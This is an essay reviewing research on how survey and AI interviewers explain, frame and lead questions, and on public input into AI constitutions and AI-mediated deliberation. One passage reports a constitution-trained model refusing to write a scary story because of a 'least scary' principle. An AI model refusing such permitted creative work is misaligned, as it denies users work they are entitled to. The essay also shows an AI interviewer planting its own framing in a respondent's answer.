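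In conversational interviewing, the interviewer still reads the question as written but may then explain it in any words that help, even if the respondent doesn't ask. The interviewer would tell the babysitter that the American employment survey counts this as one job. Supporters care more that everyone understands the question the same way than that everyone hears the same words.

Conrad and Schober, in *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, compared the two approaches in a laboratory experiment, also published as a 1997 journal article. Professional interviewers asked 12 questions from government surveys in 43 telephone interviews. People answered about invented households and workers, using floor plans, receipts and short descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answers.

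Only half of the invented situations fitted the questions easily. For example, when the interviewer asked how many half bathrooms a house had, some people had a floor plan showing a small room with a toilet and a sink, which is clearly a half bathroom. Others had a plan showing the same room with only one fixture. The survey's definition requires two fixtures, so this room doesn't count, but nobody could work that out from the question.

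| | Strictly standardised | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the situation fitted the question | 97% | 98% |
| Correct when it did not | 28% | 87% |
| Median length of interview | 3.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Explanations made almost no difference when the situation fitted the question, but they roughly tripled accuracy when it didn't. They also more than tripled the length of the interview. The gain in a real survey would depend on how often people's situations don't fit its questions.

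### Does a floor lamp count as furniture?

One of the government questions asks whether a household has bought furniture in the past year. Two people whose only relevant purchase was a floor lamp might both ask whether it counts. A strict interviewer leaves the decision to them. If one says yes because the lamp stands next to the sofa, and the other says no because it plugs into the wall, the survey records different answers for the same purchase.

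A conversational interviewer knows that the survey's definition of furniture includes tables, sofas and beds but excludes lamps, and can explain this to both lamp buyers. Both then say they haven't bought furniture, which the researchers count as correct.

"Correct" here means that an answer matches the survey's definition. The buyer could reasonably think of the lamp as furniture, but the government needs a consistent category to measure consumer prices, and people learn from the explanation what belongs in it.

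### Most people don't ask

In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) repeated the comparison with 227 Americans who answered ten questions about their own homes and purchases. Each person had two interviews about a week apart, with different interviewers. The first interview was strict for everyone, and the second was strict for 118 people and conversational for 109.

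| Second interview | Answers that differed from the first interview | Listed purchases that fitted the survey's definitions | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 11.0% | 57% | 5 minutes |
| Conversational | 21.8% | 95% | 9 minutes |

In the strict interview, one person said that five people lived in their home, then mentioned a sister in college. The interviewer asked how many they would say lived there, and the person again said five. A week later, a conversational interviewer explained that people away at school don't count, and the person changed the answer to four. The researchers had no records to check answers against, so the results show that people understood the categories better, but not that they remembered all their purchases.

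The conversational interviewers encouraged people to ask for an explanation whenever they had the slightest doubt. In the 17 conversational interviews that the researchers transcribed, people asked about only 6 of 165 questions. The interviewers explained 143 of the questions, nearly always without being asked. In the laboratory, people had asked for help in 39 per cent of the situations that didn't fit the question. Such situations were probably less common in people's own lives, which would explain part of the difference. A floor plan with a lone toilet also looks like a puzzle, whereas someone thinking about their own sofa has little reason to wonder what "furniture" means.

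People have to notice that a question is unclear before they can ask what it means, just as they have to notice a false premise before they can object to it. In the strict interviews, over 40 per cent of the purchases people listed didn't fit the survey's definitions, so misunderstandings were common even though people rarely showed signs of confusion. If an assistant's menu had a "What does this mean?" button, users who wrongly believed they understood the question wouldn't press it.

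In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) compared interviewers who could explain a question only if the person explicitly asked with interviewers who could also explain it whenever they thought the person needed help. Explanations on request made answers more accurate than no explanations did, and answers were most accurate when interviewers also volunteered explanations.

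Under the request-only rule, "Well, I babysit for two families" didn't count as a request, because the person described their situation instead of asking a question. An AI assistant with a similarly narrow definition could miss a user's confusion. For example, a user who answers the password question with "People will log in with Google" may not know whether the question still applies, and may be leaving the assistant to work that out.

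It may help to warn people that the asker's meaning could differ from theirs. In an overview of four of their experiments, Conrad and Schober report that people don't always seek the explanations they need, but often clicked on-screen definitions once they knew that doing so was essential.

Explanations that interviewers volunteer also waste some time. In the household survey, people kept their original answer after about three quarters of the explanations. *Interviewer-respondent Interactions in Conversational and Standardized Interviewing*, a study of face-to-face interviews in Germany, found that interviewers explained questions to people who had shown no confusion.

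The worry that interviewers would influence answers looks less serious. In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (2018), West, Conrad and colleagues tested this in a national face-to-face survey. Conversational interviewing improved the answers without making them depend much more on which interviewer a person got. But Conrad and Schober don't extend their results to questions about opinions, because it is unclear whether an interviewer can explain a word like "abortion" without influencing the reply.

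### Whose meaning should count?

Explaining a question helps people answer it but doesn't let them change it. The lamp buyer learns that lamps are excluded but can't have them included. If they said, "Ask me what I spent on making my home comfortable", they would be proposing a different question, and the interviewer would have to return to the official one. This is reasonable in a survey, because researchers can't add up the answers if everyone defines furniture for themselves.

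A coding assistant usually has one user and no official definitions. If it asks about passwords, it needs to find out what this user wants to build, so the user's meaning should normally count. A user who learned what the assistant meant by "password" and then picked the matching database would do well by the standard of the survey experiments, but the app would still have an unnecessary password table.

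Technical terms are an exception. Suppose an assistant asks whether an app needs "transactions", meaning groups of database changes that must either all succeed or all fail. A user who thinks the word refers to payments might say no because the app is free. The assistant should define the term without being asked, because this user won't realise that they have misunderstood it.

Asking for an explanation can also help a user reject a question's premise. Suppose an assistant asks about passwords for an app that uses Google login. If the user asks, "Which passwords do you mean?" and the assistant replies, "The ones people choose when they sign up", the user can easily see the mistake and say that nobody will choose a password. But a confident explanation could reinforce the premise. If the assistant replies, "The passwords every app with accounts needs", a user who only half understands Google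 login may stop objecting.

A user who rewords a question, for example by saying "Ask me how people should log in", doesn't need the original explained, but the assistant still has to accept the new question. It might not if its designers have given it a list of questions to get through.

### AI interviewers in conversation

Older automated telephone surveys play recordings and have people answer by pressing keys, so respondents usually can't ask what an answer means or hear part of a question again. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, point out that AI voice interviewers can respond to both requests. Three of the four authors work for VKL Research, and one of them, Leybzon, led the study of the AI telephone interviewer described earlier.

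The way an AI interviewer talks can still make such requests difficult. For *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a voice interviewer called InterviewBot by giving a 2025 OpenAI model an outline and brief instructions. InterviewBot interviewed 15 university students about how they used AI, and the researchers then classified each of its 428 turns.

The bot had instructions to ask one question at a time, but 66 of its 230 turns with a question (28.7 per cent) had at least two. Students often answered only the first. This gives the answerer a kind of choice, but the bot can't tell whether they rejected the other question, forgot it or thought they had answered it. If an assistant asked, "Where should the passwords go, and how long should they be?", the reply "Postgres" wouldn't show whether the user had anything to say about length.

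Only 4.9 per cent of the bot's turns asked for more detail or an example. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers put turns with several questions in a separate category, even if one of the questions asked for detail. Another 27.1 per cent of turns only acknowledged what the student had said.

The bot paraphrased a student's answer in 7 per cent of its turns. Students who praised its listening pointed to these paraphrases, while others found the repeated "wow, that's interesting" hollow. A paraphrase also lets people see how the bot understood them and correct any misunderstanding before the next question.

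The researchers also set the bot to stop talking when a student began to speak, so that students could interrupt to clarify or correct something. But it couldn't reliably tell a pause from the end of a turn, so it sometimes interrupted students. Someone who pauses to work out what is wrong with a question could lose the chance to object. Zhang and colleagues treat their figures as describing one model at one point in time, and newer voice models may handle pauses better.

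### When only the system may reword

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to text interviews with either a person or an AI system about times they had needed help with their studies. The AI system used a small language model in three roles: deciding whether to ask or skip a question, rewording questions to fit earlier answers, and writing follow-up questions.

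| Average per interview, except where stated | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Specificity of answers, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers, out of 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Questions skipped, all interviews together | 22 | 0 |

The AI system asked more than twice as many questions as the human interviewers in about the same time, partly because it took 3 seconds to produce a question and they took 39. Its designers also allowed it many follow-ups, and 7 of its 20 interviews reached the maximum. The differences in specificity and in characters per answer were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for human interviewers on specificity.

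Students in both groups could reply in their own words, but the researchers had chosen the main questions in advance. Both kinds of interviewer had instructions to reword a question if a student misunderstood it. A student could type a better question, but the AI system had no role dedicated to adopting it, and the next main question still came from the researchers' guide. The chat window also blocked further messages until the next question appeared, so students who had second thoughts about an answer had to wait.

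The researchers scored relevance mainly by how well an answer matched the question asked, so the high scores suggest that students seldom changed the subject. But a student who replaced a badly chosen question with a better one could get a low score for a useful reply.

Five students used the skip button, all of them with the AI interviewer. Guven and colleagues suggest that skipping may feel less rude with a machine, that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that they found its many follow-ups repetitive. If politeness kept students from skipping with the human interviewers, users may find it easier to decline an AI system's questions than a person's. But if students were tired of follow-ups, they were reacting more to this interviewer than to AI in general.

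The interview guide does let people reject one important premise. Before asking what a student needed help with, the AI interviewer asks whether they can think of a time when they needed help and got it. If they say no, it skips that group of questions. Similarly, an AI system can ask whether an app will store passwords before asking where it will store them.

### Can an interviewer explore without leading?

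An AI interviewer that follows up more actively than InterviewBot has more chances to put its own ideas into a question. It can add something the person hasn't mentioned, build a premise into the question, or evaluate the person's last reply. When one student told InterviewBot that companies might train new staff with AI simulations, the bot remarked that this could speed up learning and improve accuracy. The student hadn't claimed either benefit, so the bot had both added content and evaluated the reply.

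Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, built an interviewer that looks for themes its designers didn't anticipate. They define the value of an interview as

U = αC + γE − βL

where C is how well the answers cover the planned subtopics, E is how well they cover new ones that the person brings up, and L is the cost of asking more questions. The weights α, γ and β set how much each part matters. When the researchers compared SparkMe with other systems, fully covering a planned subtopic was worth 1/48 of a point and fully covering a new one was worth 1/24. Each question after the tenth cost 1/72. It was therefore worth asking up to three extra questions to cover a new subtopic, but only one and a half to cover a planned one.

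This formula doesn't penalise leading questions. A question that suggests an interesting answer could score as well as one that lets the person think of it, if the system treats the answer as the person's own idea. The researchers say designers could add other considerations, such as clarity or ethical constraints.

SparkMe plans ahead by simulating several possible conversations. In one published example, it interviewed a language model playing a lawyer. It simulated the lawyer saying they used AI to "stress-test" their assumptions. It then asked the lawyer to think of AI as a "stress test" for their reasoning and to explain how they intentionally designed their use of it. The reply began, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning".

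This question contained a metaphor and implied that the lawyer acted deliberately, and the reply accepted both. In the published extract, the metaphor first appears in the imagined reply that SparkMe generated. A real lawyer might have objected, but people can adopt an interviewer's words, especially if they make their habits sound more thoughtful.

Anugraha and colleagues then tested SparkMe and another AI interviewer, MimiTalk, with 70 workers, 35 for each system. They found very few leading or suggestive questions in either system's interviews. Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research also read ten transcripts from each system without knowing which had produced them. The experts gave SparkMe higher scores for responding to what people said (4.00 against 2.95 out of 5) and for following up well (3.85 against 2.70).

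They also rated how far each system let participants shape their own accounts. SparkMe scored 3.75, lower than MimiTalk's 4.20. The difference was not statistically significant, but 20 transcripts are too few to rule out a real difference. Together, the ratings and the scarcity of leading questions are fairly reassuring about obvious leading, but less so about questions like the one about the stress test, which seem to build on an earlier reply while changing its meaning.

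### Does a correction last?

An AI system may accept a correction in its next reply but return to its original framing later. For example, a user might explain that the app will store login tokens instead of passwords, and the assistant might say "Understood" and then ask how long the passwords should be. To judge whether a correction worked, researchers would have to check the system's later questions and what it finally builds or records.

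None of these studies of AI interviewers reports how often a correction lasted. Zhang and colleagues counted how often InterviewBot paraphrased an answer, which doesn't show how often students accepted the paraphrase or whether the bot used it later. Guven and colleagues discarded four AI interviews from their first day because the system had malfunctioned, including by repeating questions. They don't link this to corrections, but the repeated questions show that an interviewer can fail to use an answer it already has.

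Some of the answerer's changes are more likely to last with SparkMe, because it keeps notes on each reply and can add a new subtopic to its agenda. This lets it return to something the person brought up several questions earlier. But the new subtopic has to fall within one of the interview's existing topics. A worker discussing AI tools can lead SparkMe to ask about unwritten rules among colleagues, but probably can't turn the interview into one about low pay.

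People may find it harder to remove a subtopic than to add one. SparkMe judges whether an answer covers a subtopic by looking for a situation, a task, an action and a result. A worker who says "My employer has no AI policy, so that doesn't apply" has answered fully but described none of the four, so the system may treat the subtopic as unfinished and ask again.

Researchers could test this by having a scripted user correct an assistant's false premise early in a project and then answer ten more of its questions. They could count how many of those questions still relied on the premise, and check whether the finished code contained a password table. They could also vary whether the user typed the correction under "Other", in a general reply or in the ordinary chat, to see whether this affects how long the assistant follows it.

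In the meantime, an assistant can help users check that it has understood. After the correction about Google login, it could say, "So the app won't store any passwords. I'll remove the password table and the reset page from the plan." If it only said "Understood", the user might not learn until much later that the reset page was still in the plan.

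## What happens when answerers write the questions themselves?

When a user rewords an assistant's question, the new wording affects only that conversation. Some systems that consult many people show one participant's words to the others, who then vote on them or respond to them, so an objection can spread. If one of ten developers planning an app together writes "The app shouldn't store passwords", the other nine see a possibility they may have missed, whereas only the asker would see it if the developer typed it under "Other".

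Even in systems that let people write the items themselves, organisers have kept a good deal of control over the framing.

### Voting on other people's ideas

In *Wiki Surveys*, Salganik and Levy (2015) proposed surveys that grow as people answer them, much as Wikipedia grows through its readers' edits. Anyone can create one on the researchers' website, All Our Ideas. In October 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used it to collect ideas for the city's sustainability plan.

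The Mayor's Office started with 25 "seed" ideas from its earlier consultations, such as making big buildings more energy-efficient. Each visitor to the website saw a random pair of ideas and picked the one they thought was better "for creating a greener, greater New York City", or chose "I can't decide". They could vote on as many pairs as they liked and submit their own ideas at any point. If the Mayor's Office approved an idea, it joined the pool for later visitors to vote on.

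The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran a similar survey about the most important action to take in education.

| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Seed ideas | 25 | 60 |
| Ideas that participants submitted | 464 | 534 |
| Submitted ideas that the organisers admitted | 244 | 231 |
| Participants' ideas among the ten highest-scoring | 8 | 7 |

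Participants wrote eight of the top ten ideas in New York's survey, but they had also written 91 per cent of the final pool, so ten ideas drawn at random would have included about nine of theirs. Salganik and Levy report that participants' ideas scored lower on average than the seeds but varied more, and that there were many more of them. The survey therefore shows that officials would have missed most of the top ten if they had relied on their own list, but not that residents write better ideas than officials.

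Some of the successful ideas were new to the organisers, such as plugging ships in port into the electricity grid so they don't run their engines. Others reframed familiar ideas. New York's top idea was to keep the city's drinking water clean by banning fracking, a method of extracting gas, in the area that supplies it. Staff at the Mayor's Office said they would have written "protect the watershed" instead.

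Participants could write only the answers, though. A resident who cared more about rents than sustainability could submit "Lower the rents", but the Mayor's Office could turn it down. Even if the office accepted it, other visitors would have to judge it as a way to make the city greener. Salganik and Levy hoped other researchers would build wiki surveys in which participants help write the questions too.

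### Estimating votes that nobody cast

An idea that someone submits in January has had less time to collect votes than one from October, and people who left before January never saw it. Salganik and Levy therefore estimate how much each person values every idea, including those the person never saw. If θ(j,i) is the value that person j places on idea i, the estimated chance that this person would choose idea i over idea k is

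Φ(θ(j,i) − θ(j,k))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability. Equal values give 50 per cent, and a lead of one unit gives about 84 per cent. An idea's score is the average of these chances across all participants and all rival ideas, multiplied by 100. An idea with a score of 50 should win half of its contests.

The model fills the gaps by assuming that people's values for each idea follow a bell curve and estimating the missing values from the votes of people who saw the idea. This is fair to late ideas if late voters resemble early ones. If early voters came mainly from community meetings and later ones from social media, a late idea's score would mostly reflect the later group's tastes.

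"I can't decide" is about as ambiguous as "don't know", because a visitor might choose it when both ideas are excellent, both are bad or one makes no sense. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) points out that choosing between pairs may not be useful when the options could deserve equal weight or when a gain for one isn't a loss for another. Salganik and Levy see forced choices as an advantage for a city that has limited money and must set priorities.

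### A constitution from public statements

Polis, an online platform for consulting large groups, avoids forced choices by asking people to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time. Participants can also submit statements for others to vote on. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write a constitution for an AI model. A constitution is a list of principles that developers use in training so that the model learns to favour responses that fit them.

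Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how this worked. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but who already knew something about generative AI. These participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted them into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

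GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

GAC stands for "group-aware consensus". If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, which would have just missed the cut-off of 0.723. The organisers set this cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was already using. They merged similar statements and ended up with 75 principles.

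*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The formula addresses part of this objection. Group A had 708 people and group B had 386. If everyone in A and 30 per cent of B had supported a statement, it would have had 75 per cent support overall but a score of only 0.3, far below the cut-off.

Neither group, whatever its size, could therefore win alone, and the formula favours statements that hardly anyone minds. The groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, so the constitution left out both views but included "Choose the response that has the most good qualities".

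### What the seed statements fixed

The organisers wrote 21 seed statements for Polis, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made little difference, because participants soon added many more statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

A comparison of the seeds with the finished constitution mostly supports this. Nine of the 21 seeds (43 per cent) appear in it, some almost word for word and others merged with participants' statements. A little under half of all statements reached the cut-off, so the seeds did no better than the rest. Participants also added concerns that no seed had mentioned, such as making the AI accessible to people with disabilities.

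But the seeds were also examples of what to write. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed statements outside the project's scope. In the main consultation, they could add a statement only after voting on 30, or on all of them if there were fewer. This reduced duplicates and nonsense, but the first participants had to read all the seeds before writing anything, and later ones had to read 30 examples of what other people considered a rule.

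Every seed statement began with "The AI should" or "The AI shouldn't". Someone who wanted to say "AI companies should publish their safety tests" would have had to break the pattern and risk having the statement removed as irrelevant. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address how the public could influence organisational and governance decisions about AI.

### Removing and rewriting statements

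Moderators cut about three quarters of the 1,127 statements, leaving 275, or slightly fewer if that count includes the seeds. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant statements, and any they couldn't understand. In New York, the Mayor's Office rejected 220 of the 464 submitted ideas as inappropriate or duplicates.

Removing a duplicate loses little because the idea stays in the pool, but judging relevance gives moderators more power. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't do that. An AI agent with access to email could, so the participant had raised a reasonable question that didn't fit the project.

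Where possible, the moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them. They changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", which narrowed the protection to users. The organisers then had to turn each selected statement into an instruction for choosing between two responses. In the final constitution, the model should choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The participant's proposed ban on harassment had become a principle about how users perceive a response.

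Huang and colleagues tried to change the wording as little as possible, and several people independently merged similar statements before agreeing on a version. But they describe no step in which the people who wrote the statements approved the edited text, and a small change in wording can affect what the model does. One principle was to choose the "least scary" response. The trained model declined the researchers' request for a very scary story about death, while a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution wrote one. Whoever proposed the principle may well have wanted an AI that doesn't frighten people, rather than one that refuses to write horror stories.

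### The few who write and the many who vote

Most people who are allowed to write an item don't write one. Salganik and Levy calculate that a limit of one idea per person would have excluded nearly half of the ideas submitted in New York, which implies that only about 250 people, or one in six, submitted any. In the OECD survey, about one in five did. Everyone else voted on items from this minority and the organisers. Much as with a survey list, voters could easily overlook a problem that nobody had written down.

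Salganik and Levy deliberately accept unequal participation. They argue that a survey that takes the same amount of information from everyone wastes what the keenest people could add, and the keenest people don't decide which ideas win. The scoring formula counts each participant once, however often they vote. But when someone votes only twice, nearly all of their estimated preferences come from other people's votes, so frequent voters have more influence than the formula suggests. Salganik and Levy also point out that the participants weren't a random sample of New Yorkers.

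### Criticising an AI's draft

Another way to reduce this inequality is to have everyone write. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator that does this. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

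Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading drafts. The participants ranked those drafts themselves, and each wrote a critique of the winner. The system then used the critiques to write revised statements, which the group ranked again.

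In three sets of groups, with 1,692 participants altogether, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the time. The researchers ran another experiment with 245 people to check whether this was just because the revised statement came later, or because people had worked on it. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. People gave higher rankings to the statements from that version, so what they wrote did make a difference.

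The critiques especially helped people who disagreed with the rest of their group. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view. The researchers used a language model to measure how close each group statement was to each side's opinions. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones.

However, people's own opinions moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in about 30 per cent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, but it didn't rise in a separate experiment where people only read each other's opinions, so the AI's statements evidently made a difference. They may have helped people see what they had in common, or a well-written compromise may just be persuasive. The researchers found no evidence that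 political bias in the AI caused the shifts.

### Whose words are they?

In 67 per cent of discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. In 60 per cent, they reported no change of view. Both must have been true in at least 27 per cent of discussions, which means that people in those discussions preferred the AI's wording even though they didn't think they had changed their minds.

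This counts against the idea that paraphrasing always takes something away from the author. Many people find it hard to put a political opinion into words, and an AI can help. But people can also adopt an AI's framing along with its wording, as the simulated lawyer did when SparkMe suggested a "stress test". Participants' preference for the group statement doesn't show which of these happened.

The Habermas Machine also makes objections harder to pass on. In Polis or a wiki survey, other participants read an objection in roughly the author's words, if it gets past the moderators. In the Habermas Machine, people write in private, and the others see an objection only if the AI includes it in a statement. If one of five developers wrote that the app shouldn't store passwords, and the AI summarised this as "some of us have concerns about password security", the other four wouldn't learn about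 the false premise. The developer could object again in the critique, but would depend on the same AI to pass the objection on.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, recognises that people may feel poorly represented by the drafts they have to choose from. The system prevented identical drafts but had no special mechanism to make them diverse. The essay responds that the AI's statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, revise or reject. It also suggests letting participants see and correct the system's predictions about their preferences, which would help when the AI has misunderstood someone, if they notice the mistake.

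The problem could be worse in larger groups. The essay proposes consulting 1,000 residents by dividing them into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, combining these into ten statements and then combining those into one. A resident's objection would have to survive three rounds of AI summarising. The essay notes that people could inspect the statements at each level, so a determined resident could at least find out where the objection was dropped.

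Some critics object to the whole approach. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) challenge the common view among researchers in their field that AI can improve deliberation, even if it isn't a complete solution. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should enhance the "human and relational elements" of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues admit that people who never meet can't build relationships or read each other's expressions, but they reply that private writing spares people the social pressure of face-to-face discussion and so could make it easier to object.

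### Who chooses the topic?

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could criticise the AI's statements, but they didn't choose what to discuss. A language model generated the questions from a few examples, and the researchers vetted them to avoid provoking offensive comments, which left about 5,500. For a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population, the organisers chose nine issues that earlier participants had rated as important. This gave some members of the public influence over the agenda, but not the people in the assembly. Someone who thought the voting age was a distraction from a more serious problem could say so in a critique but couldn't change the topic.

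The essay on AI mediation describes a use of the system that could reduce this control. The AI could report what a group agrees and disagrees about instead of writing a shared opinion, and the group could then discuss its disagreements. Suppose an assistant asked the ten developers where to store passwords, and several replied that people would log in with Google. The AI could report that the group agrees on Google login but disagrees about how long users should stay logged in. The next question would then come from the developers' replies instead of the assistant's mistake, provided that the developers could reject a report that misrepresented them.

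## How much of the AI's framing remains after a free answer?

A user who tells an assistant that people will log in with Google can get the password table removed from the plan. But the user has read the assistant's question, which may continue to affect what they believe, what they compare other options with, or which parts of the project they think about. Psychologists and consumer researchers have found lasting effects even when people knew that a question was biased, absurd or hypothetical. Most of their experiments used human questioners or printed questions, but one from 2026 measured how closely people checked an AI assistant's work after answering its questions.

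### Suspicion that survives a denial

Suppose the assistant asks, "Should I replace the login library because of its security problems?" The user replies that the library has no security problems, and the assistant keeps it. The user might still trust the library a little less than before.

In *Incrimination through innuendo* (1981), Daniel Wegner and colleagues found that readers thought worse of a person after seeing a newspaper headline that only asked whether they were involved in something disreputable. Even a headline denying it seemed to do some damage. Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, found that innuendo about misconduct in short news dispatches lowered people's opinion of an invented Alaskan state senator compared with a control group. The researchers had balanced the groups by how corrupt people thought the government was, so differences in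 cynicism are unlikely to explain the result.

In both studies, people read about a stranger and had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the suggestion. A user who has worked with the login library for years should be harder to influence, but one who only knows its name is in much the same position as the newspaper readers.

Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argue in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that the effect arises because listeners expect people in a cooperative conversation to say only what they have evidence for, and so assume that someone who asks a leading question has grounds for it. To test this, they recorded interviews in which four women each answered six questions meant to draw out signs of extroversion, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", and six meant to draw out signs of introversion, such as one about when they had felt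 left out of a group. Then 155 male students each rated how extroverted one of the women was, on scales from 1 to 7. Some heard only the questions, some only the answers and some both. A control group, which heard no interview, gave an average rating of 4.40.

| What the students heard | Rating after questions about introversion | Rating after questions about extroversion |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 |
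| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 |
| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 |

The students who heard only the questions recognised that the questions were biased, and said that the woman's answers would depend more on what she was asked than on her personality. They still rated her as the kind of person the questions implied, so they evidently treated the questions as evidence about her.

### When the answer carries the framing

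The same experiment shows how a question can affect a free answer. The women answered in their own words, and the only rule was that they couldn't repeat or rephrase the question. Nearly everyone can remember times when they were lively and times when they felt left out, so each woman could answer both sets of questions honestly and give very different impressions of herself. Students who heard only the answers gave ratings almost two points apart, depending on which questions the women had been asked.

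In a second experiment, the researchers told some listeners that the questions had been drawn from a fishbowl, so the interviewer had no grounds for asking them. The questions alone then no longer influenced these listeners, but the answers still did.

This matters when someone else relies on the answers. An AI interviewer might ask a worker six questions about frustration with a new tool and pass the replies to a manager. Even if the worker answered accurately, the manager could overestimate the worker's frustration. Printing the questions beside the answers may not help much. In Swann and colleagues' first experiment, students who heard both judged the questions no more biased than the control group did, apparently because they concentrated on the answers.

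A worker could prevent this by rejecting the premise or adding what the questions left out, such as "I like the tool, and these are small complaints." People seldom do this when a question asks about something they have experienced at least occasionally. Swann and colleagues describe one highly introverted person who, when asked how they livened up parties, replied, "I have never been to a party in my life." The researchers call such replies extremely rare.

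### Numbers and comparisons

A question can also change what seems like a lot or a little. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) studied anchoring, the pull of a number on later estimates, by asking some people whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others whether he died before or after the age of 140. Everyone could safely reject the number, but those asked about 140 then gave higher estimates of his age at death.

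A coding assistant could have the same influence by asking, "Should login sessions last more or less than 90 days?" A user who thinks 90 days is ridiculous might answer "much less" and choose 30, when they would have said 7 if the assistant hadn't mentioned a number. The 90-day figure would have influenced the user even though they rejected it and answered in their own words.

People can also judge an option by comparing it with the others on offer. Fitzsimons, Hutchinson and colleagues (2002), in *Non-Conscious Influences on Consumer Choice*, point out that a car that does 35 miles to the gallon looks good next to one that does 30 and poor next to one that does 40. Adding an option that is clearly worse than another can also change what people choose, even though hardly anyone wants it. This second effect is stronger when people have to justify their choice. An assistant that asks "Why did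 you pick that?" may therefore get a better argument for a choice that the list has already influenced.

The experiments on worse options measured choices from a list, so they don't show whether someone who types an answer under "Other" would still compare their own idea with the options they had just read. The review is also old. Anchoring has replicated well since then, but much of the research on unconscious priming has not, so the review's broader claim that unconscious influences pervade choice needs more caution than the specific results about comparisons.

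### Hypothetical questions

Someone who asks a hypothetical question doesn't claim that anything is true, so the person answering has no false premise to reject. In 2000, callers in a notorious telephone poll asked South Carolina voters whether they would vote for John McCain if they learned that he had fathered an illegitimate child, and the callers could deny having accused him of anything.

*Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making* (Fitzsimons and Shiv, 2001) reports several experiments on hypothetical questions. In one, according to Stanford GSB's *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* (2011), a question like those in push polls reduced the share of participants who voted for the candidate it targeted. Participants knew the questions were hypothetical but couldn't keep them from affecting their choices. Interviews afterwards suggested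 they weren't aware of the effect.

Thinking harder increased the hypothetical question's influence, mainly when the hypothetical information was relevant to the decision. With the Moses question, by contrast, extra time helped some people notice the mistake. People who think longer about a false premise may remember the fact that contradicts it. A hypothetical question contains no mistake to find, so they spend the extra time considering the unpleasant possibility.

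In *Wolves in sheep's clothing*, Moore, Neal and colleagues (2012) attribute the effect to accessibility, or how easily something comes to mind. If a voter already associates politicians with corruption, a question about an imaginary bribe makes that association easier to recall when they vote, even if the question doesn't convince them that the candidate took a bribe.

In one of these experiments, real prospective jurors filled in a questionnaire that told them not to draw conclusions about the case from its questions. Some had to say how learning that the defendant was a gang member would affect their impartiality. Stanford GSB reports that they later gave more guilty verdicts and harsher sentences on paper than those who hadn't seen the question, so the instruction apparently didn't stop the question from influencing them.

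Moore and colleagues also found that awareness and delay weaken the effect. Medical News Today describes an experiment in which people seemed to correct for the question's influence, judging the defendant guilty less often and recommending shorter sentences. Whether awareness helps probably depends on what people become aware of. Shiv says reminding people that a situation is hypothetical does little, because they attend to its content anyway, but that people who know how such questions affect them can correct for it.

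An assistant might reasonably ask, "If Google's login service failed for a day, would you want passwords as a backup?" A user who says no may still worry more about outages afterward, even though the assistant has given no evidence that one is likely. If the assistant knows how often the service has failed, it could add that, since the record is a better guide to the risk than how vividly the user can imagine a failure.

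### Warnings after the question

An AI system that discovers its own mistake can warn the user. Memory researchers call such a warning a post-warning when it comes after the misleading information and before people report what they remember.

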